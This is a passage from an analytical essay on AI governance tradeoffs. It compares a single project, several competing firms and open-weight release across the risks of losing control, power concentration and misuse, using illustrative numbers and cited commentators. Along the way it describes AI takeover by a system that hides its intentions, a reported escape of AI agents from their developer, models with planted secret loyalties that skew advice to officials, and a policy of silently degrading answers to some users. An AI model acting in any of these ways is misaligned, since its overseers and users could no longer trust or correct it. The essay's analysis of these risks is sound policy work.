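The percentages may be unreliable because the experts were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. The study also defines power centralization broadly, so its 18% is not an estimate of the chance of dictatorship. Forecasting tournaments have produced lower estimates for catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, partly because they counted only disasters that killed around 800 million people.

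The study also required a judgment about how bad different outcomes are. It puts permanent authoritarian rule in the same category as a million deaths, but includes the caveat that such rule might be closer to 100 million. Using the higher figure would multiply *w* by 100. The study also doesn't cover how the risks would change under a single project or open release, so its figures can't fill in the table of arrangements.

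### If one threat dwarfs the others

A threat can be large enough to decide the matter, as some people believe, only if the choice of arrangement affects it. If the risk of losing control were 40 points higher under all three options in the original example, every total would rise by 40 and the best option would stay the same. If the risk were instead five times as high under each option, the differences between the options would grow. The single project would then be best up to *w* = 2, and open release only above about 4.7. A pessimist about AI therefore needs evidence both that the danger is large and that centralizing reduces it.

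Others dismiss loss of control. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into steps, finds eight speakers who see AI as a tool without a will of its own, so any danger to civilization must come from the people using it. Removing the loss-of-control column from the example makes several firms the best arrangement for *w* between 1/3 and 4/3, and open release the best above 4/3. The choice shifts toward distribution because the invented figures assume that centralizing reduces loss of control.

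### Threats that affect one another

The example has so far treated the threats as separate, but a small group can use AI to dominate everyone else only if the AI obeys them. If people lose control of the AI, it holds the power, and it hardly matters which company or president gave the first instructions.

If the percentages in the power column apply only when people keep control, the results change little. People keep control 92% of the time under the single project, so its overall chance of power concentration falls from 12% to about 11%. The other two figures also fall slightly, and the range in which several firms are best moves from 0.67–2 to about 0.71–2.2.

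It becomes a major one for a pessimist. If the risk of losing control is 48%, 50% and 52% under the three options, people keep control only about half the time, which roughly halves the chances of power concentration. The single project is then best up to *w* = 1.2, and open release is best only above about 3.8. The extra 40 points matter because a person who expects to lose control of AI has less reason to fear the people who would have controlled it.

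The same dependence means that better methods of control would make it more likely that a group could abuse an obedient AI. That isn't an argument against such methods, but some of the risk they remove may return as a risk of abuse.

Racing can raise all three risks. Forethought observes that preventing AI takeover, theft and coups takes time and investment, which hurried developers may not provide. The three risks can be estimated separately and added without counting racing twice, as long as each estimate includes racing's effect. But the close-race example changed only one column, and someone who changes their mind about how close the race is should revise all three.

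### Could a more detailed option pass?

A carefully designed version of an arrangement might do better than its row in the first table suggests. For instance, a government could keep several firms but require the leader to sell its competitors the weights of older models. Forethought suggests models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of the leader's best one. This would limit how far the leader could pull ahead without making it share its strongest model. It would probably also raise two of the risks slightly, because it would bring competitors closer and put valuable weights in more places where thieves could find them.

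Changing how developers train models doesn't avoid the problem either. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training, which is spread over several computing clusters, from decentralized training, in which a community contributes the computing power. They think decentralized AI could reduce harmful concentrations of power, but warn that these methods could also spread dangerous capabilities and make training harder for governments to detect or shut down.

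The choice of baseline can make an option look better than it is. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends comparing its partnership of allied governments and companies with a single corporate project and a single national one. The partnership could plausibly concentrate power less than either, but it would still concentrate power more than several competing firms would.

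It is fairest to refine all the options at once. Hadshar and Davidson want either a single project with strict limits on its power, or several projects that need a central body's approval before training much more capable AI. They expect good versions of the two to occur together, because both depend heavily on the US government doing its job well. A government competent enough to keep a single project accountable could probably also regulate several companies properly. Comparing a well-run project with badly regulated companies is unfair because it assumes a better government for the project than for the companies.

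## How should one choose when no option is robust?

When every arrangement raises some risk, choosing one means accepting more of one danger to get less of another. Making that choice openly requires stating how likely each catastrophe is under each option, how bad it would be compared with the others, and what evidence would change the choice.

Suppose an official uses the invented figures from the earlier comparison and counts all three catastrophes as equally bad. Several firms total 20 and a single project 22, so she chooses several firms. She adds that she would switch if a merger cut the risk of losing control to below 6%, instead of the 8% she expects. Her critics can now bring evidence about the 8%, or argue that she overrates the harm of dictatorship. Expertise in AI settles only the first of these arguments.

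People more often call their preferred option safe and count only the threats it reduces. The July letter in favor of open weights, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, says that relying solely on closed models "is not inherently safe", because they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect (Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*). That is true, but an altered copy of an open model can also fail where nobody is monitoring it. On the other side, thezvi writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that frontier open-weight models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this, though he acknowledges a tradeoff by adding that someone might still think the unsafe option worthwhile.

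Researchers also tend to stay with the risks their own field studies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from AI safety, which mostly studies future dangers, and AI ethics, which has paid more attention to present injustice. They had a language model score each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and combined both fields' concerns. The model classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, and only 59 papers as mapping the disagreements while looking for common ground. This suggests that few researchers have had to weigh their own field's risks against another's. It doesn't show that most of these papers are deficient, since a paper on biased hiring software need not discuss AI takeover.

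Stating numbers can make a guess look like a measurement, and an official can choose the numbers to justify a decision she has already made. Giving ranges helps with the first problem. Publishing the numbers before the decision, along with the evidence that would change them, helps with the second, because she can't then change the threshold without others noticing.

### What people could undo

Common advice under uncertainty is to keep options open. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring 10 units of benefit if the model is harmless and 40 units of harm if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 10%. Publishing now has an expected value of 5. If a year of testing would settle whether the model is dangerous but reduce the benefit by 2 units, waiting has an expected value of 7.2.

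Whether to wait depends on what happens during the year's delay. If the delay added a 5% chance that the developer became too powerful to remove, and that outcome meant a loss of 60, waiting would be worth only 4.2. Waiting is also worse than publishing if the developer learns nothing during the year, because it then faces the same gamble with less to gain.

Irreversibility counts against both extremes, centralized and distributed. Nobody can recall published weights, and if developers later decide that a published model is unacceptably dangerous, Tse and colleagues leave the response to the wider ecosystem. However, the harm a release adds depends on what is already available, so a model that only repeats cheap and accessible abilities adds little risk. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason for caution about the first model to make a dangerous ability public, but a much weaker one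 about later models with the same ability.

Entrenched power could be just as hard to reverse. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, argues that strikes and uprisings would be ineffective if machines did all the economic and military work. AI systems could preserve a dictator's values after his death, and a government that dominated the whole world would have no foreign rival to bring it down.

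Releases and concentrations of power become irreversible in different ways. A release is a single act with a date and a known decision-maker, so people can object beforehand, but nobody can undo it afterwards. Power can concentrate gradually, through a merger, then an exclusive contract, then the replacement of some officials. A later government could reverse any one of these steps, but by the time the combination is dangerous, the people who would have reversed it may no longer be able to. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, note that power could also concentrate all at once, if someone hacked the AI systems or seized control of them by force.

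The evidence is better for the first kind, because people can't recall a file from thousands of computers, whereas permanent rule through AI is a prediction about a kind of government that has never existed. Past dictatorships fell, but often because of pressures that Hadshar expects AI to remove, so history is only limited reassurance.

Having several firms with controlled access keeps the most options open, because a government could still merge the firms and a developer could still publish its model. But one firm may pull far ahead, or a developer abroad may publish an equivalent model, so a government that does nothing for two years may end up with one of the extremes by default.

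### Which dangers give warning

There is more time to choose when a danger becomes visible early. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander uses this to decide where political effort should go. He thinks governments hate preparing for a disaster but react strongly after it begins, as they did after September 11 and the start of COVID. Demanding early action therefore uses up a lot of political goodwill, so he would do it only for dangers where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

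In his view, AI takeover is such a danger. A system clever enough to seize power would hide its intentions until it was ready, and learning to control it could take years. Misuse of open-weight models is different because, although criminals might do billions of dollars of damage by hacking, the government would act long before the internet collapsed.

He expects warnings in biology too, because AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective. He thinks an anthrax mailing that killed two people instead of one would be enough to make the government ban everything. He therefore wants people who worry about AI takeover to state their prediction about open weights honestly, but to campaign on takeover rather than on open weights, and to let others respond when the first disaster comes.

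Alexander himself raises the main objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack between the two stages. Going from twice to 1,000 times as effective takes about nine doublings. If attacks happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none during that period is as follows.

| Effectiveness doubles every | Length of the warning period | Chance of no attack, at one every two years | Chance of no attack, at four a year |
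|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 years | 22% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 month | 9 months | 69% | 5% |
| 2 weeks | 4 months | 84% | 25% |

He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which would move the world from the third column to the fourth. More frequent attacks would make a warning almost certain if progress is slow, but even four attacks a year would leave a one-in-four chance of no warning if effectiveness doubled every two weeks. He also thinks hacking alone would get people's attention.

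A warning is useful only if people understand it and can still act. Investigators would have to discover that the attacker used AI, and legislators would have to agree on a response. Even then, a ban could stop only later open-weight models. The plan therefore works only if danger grows gradually from model to model and foreign developers stop too.

thezvi also expects smaller disasters from misuse before a full loss of control, but doubts that people will react in earnest until something catastrophic happens. By then, he thinks, even the best remaining response would involve widespread surveillance. The reaction to July's break-in at Hugging Face gives each of them some support. OpenAI paused training, and two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model in a crisis. But the bill covers only models that a company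 hosts, so this response to a warning would leave open-weight models untouched.

The same break-in complicates Alexander's claim about takeover. AI agents escaped their developer's control, and people noticed within days. Weaker systems can evidently show warning signs that a more capable one would avoid showing. His argument is still strong for the final stage, when a system could hide its intentions, but people who want early action on takeover can now cite this incident.

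People can see plenty of warning signs that power is concentrating and still disagree about what they mean. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War a "warning shot". But someone who fears the government sees officials punishing a company that refused them, while Defense Secretary Hegseth saw unelected executives trying to dictate terms to the military. Unlike an anthrax attack, whose victims everyone would recognize, a gradual concentration of power may benefit many people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines voters who go along with it because they are getting richer.

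Hadshar (2025) also worries that people could lose the ability to see what is happening. She imagines a US president proposing to block a merger between two AI companies. A powerful government council, whose AI systems secretly favor one of the companies, produces economic models that predict collapse if he goes ahead. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, which the same two companies built, and the advisers defend the merger. Every step is speculative, but the example shows how warnings about AI systems might reach people only through those systems.

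A sudden seizure of power could come with as little warning as an AI takeover, because human plotters also hide their plans. Alexander's rule that effort should go first to dangers that give no warning therefore covers hidden loyalties as well. Hadshar notes that auditing a model's goals makes it harder for people or AI systems to tamper with those goals, so some early work on one danger would also help with the other.

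### Improving whichever arrangement arises

In a research note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson say they would rather work to make good versions of both a single project and multiple projects more likely than promote one over the other, because they find it easier to rank the versions within each category than to choose between the categories. Their examples of work that helps in either case include better security and reliable ways to stop developers from planting secret loyalties in AI systems.

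Improving whichever arrangement emerges can reduce risk more than promoting the safer one. Suppose a good version of either arrangement carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and a bad version 30%, and that one arrangement is 5 points riskier than the other on average. Raising the chance of a good version by 10 percentage points reduces the risk by 2 points. Raising the chance of the safer arrangement by the same amount reduces it by only half a point, and increases it if the person has misjudged which one is safer. This comparison assumes that the two chances are equally easy to change. A researcher who knows how to audit models but has no say over mergers should work on audits. A senator with the deciding vote on a merger might do more good through that vote.

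The approach is also not entirely neutral. A government that builds an exceptionally secure data center for frontier training makes a single project better, but also makes one easier to start. The approach also covers only controlled models, since protecting weights from theft doesn't help when the developer intends to publish them.

Some decisions also have a deadline. A company with a finished model must publish the weights or keep them, and a legislature considering a merger bill must pass it or leave the firms separate. Putting off the decision keeps the current arrangement, which has its own risks. Decision-makers then have to rely on their current estimates of how likely each outcome is and how much it matters, though they can often take a smaller step. For example, a developer can let outside researchers examine the weights without posting them online. Ordinary users would lose most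 of the benefits of openness, and a researcher might leak the weights, but the developer could still publish them later.

If she must approve a merger, she can give it an end date, though Hadshar warns that people in authority might remove limits on their power once those limits become inconvenient.

### Who may decide?

The people best placed to make these choices don't bear most of the risk. Suppose publishing a model would earn its developer $2 billion but carry a 1% chance of a disaster that cost everyone else $1 trillion. The expected cost to the public is $10 billion. But the company can't lose more than it has, so if it is worth $50 billion, its own expected loss is only $500 million and publishing looks profitable. A president considering a national project faces a similar temptation, because if the project made him impossible to remove, other people would suffer most of the harm.

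In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski objects to companies making such decisions at all. He describes a policy under which Anthropic could silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticized it, but Konwinski thought the real problem was that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make".

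This is a good objection to secret rules, but it also applies to open release. A company that publishes a dangerous model decides for everybody, including people who would have opposed publication. The decision also falls to whichever developer is most willing to publish. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes it is 65%.

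Governments have a better claim, since voters can replace them, but they answer only to their own citizens. Tse and colleagues point out that the same model can be acceptable in one society and too dangerous in another with weaker defenses. A release reaches both societies, but residents of the second have no vote in the first.

No existing body represents everyone at risk, so any decision-maker will have a flawed mandate. Separating the parts of the decision would still help. Specialists can estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but they have no special authority on whether a pandemic is worse than a dictatorship. An elected legislature has a better claim to make that judgment, in public and preferably after hearing from other countries.

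Konwinski proposes a publicly supported research commons with enough compute and access to advanced models for independent scientists to work at the frontier. He accepts that it couldn't match the largest companies' budgets. It would give legislators experts who don't depend on the companies they are judging, but somebody would still have to decide which of the commons' models to publish.

### Why the world cannot divide its bets

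An investor unsure which of two companies will succeed can buy shares in both. The world might seem able to do the same, with some countries keeping frontier AI in one project and others releasing it openly.

Each choice changes what the other can achieve. One country's restrictions on a model, or its monopoly on an ability, last only until someone elsewhere publishes an equivalent.

The odds also differ from those of a diversified investment. If an investor splits her money between two companies that each have an independent 5% chance of failing, she loses everything only if both fail, and the chance of that is 0.25%. If half the world's countries choose one arrangement and half another, and each arrangement has an independent 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe, the world is ruined if either does so, and the chance of that is 9.75%.

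Some harms stay local. If one country becomes a dictatorship, people elsewhere may remain free, as long as the dictator's AI isn't powerful enough to conquer them. Having countries make different choices about AI therefore partly hedges against tyranny, but it does little against an engineered virus. Governments can also treat AI abilities differently, for example by allowing open coding models while restricting help with pathogens. That can reduce total risk, but it doesn't hedge the choice about any one ability, because each ability is either public or not.

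### Which mistakes could people still correct?

Supporters of restriction, openness and a halt differ most in which mistakes they think people could still correct. Amodei fears that a defense against an engineered virus would come too late, but his position also assumes that governments could still restrain companies like his own. Konwinski calls safety "error correction" and cites medicine and aviation, which improved because people could openly find mistakes. He trusts a broad community to correct technical errors, but doesn't trust a few companies to correct themselves. His comparison suits software, where defenders can repair a flaw after an attack. It suits pandemics less well, because an epidemic can keep spreading, while a plane crash kills only people on board or on the ground below.

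Scher and colleagues want a halt because they think governments could lift it if it proved unnecessary, but nobody could correct the mistake of building a superintelligence that escapes control. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the main argument against a halt, which is that people will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure and to protect against other AI systems (quoted in Willison, 2026). On that view, a halt could also be a mistake that people discovered too late, if someone secretly broke it and nobody else had an adequate defense. OpenAI sells powerful AI systems, though Pachocki adds that the need for defenses must not become an excuse for recklessness.

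thezvi locates the disagreement elsewhere. He thinks most advocates of open weights simply don't expect AI to become much more capable than it is. That probably explains a good deal, since people can correct most mistakes with a weak system. But it doesn't explain why Amodei and Scher, who both expect far more powerful AI, disagree about whether developers should stop or only slow down.

Researchers can test parts of this judgment, for example by planting a hidden loyalty in a model to see whether auditors find it, or by measuring how quickly hospitals repair a known flaw. But they can't test whether people could remove a government that no longer needed them.
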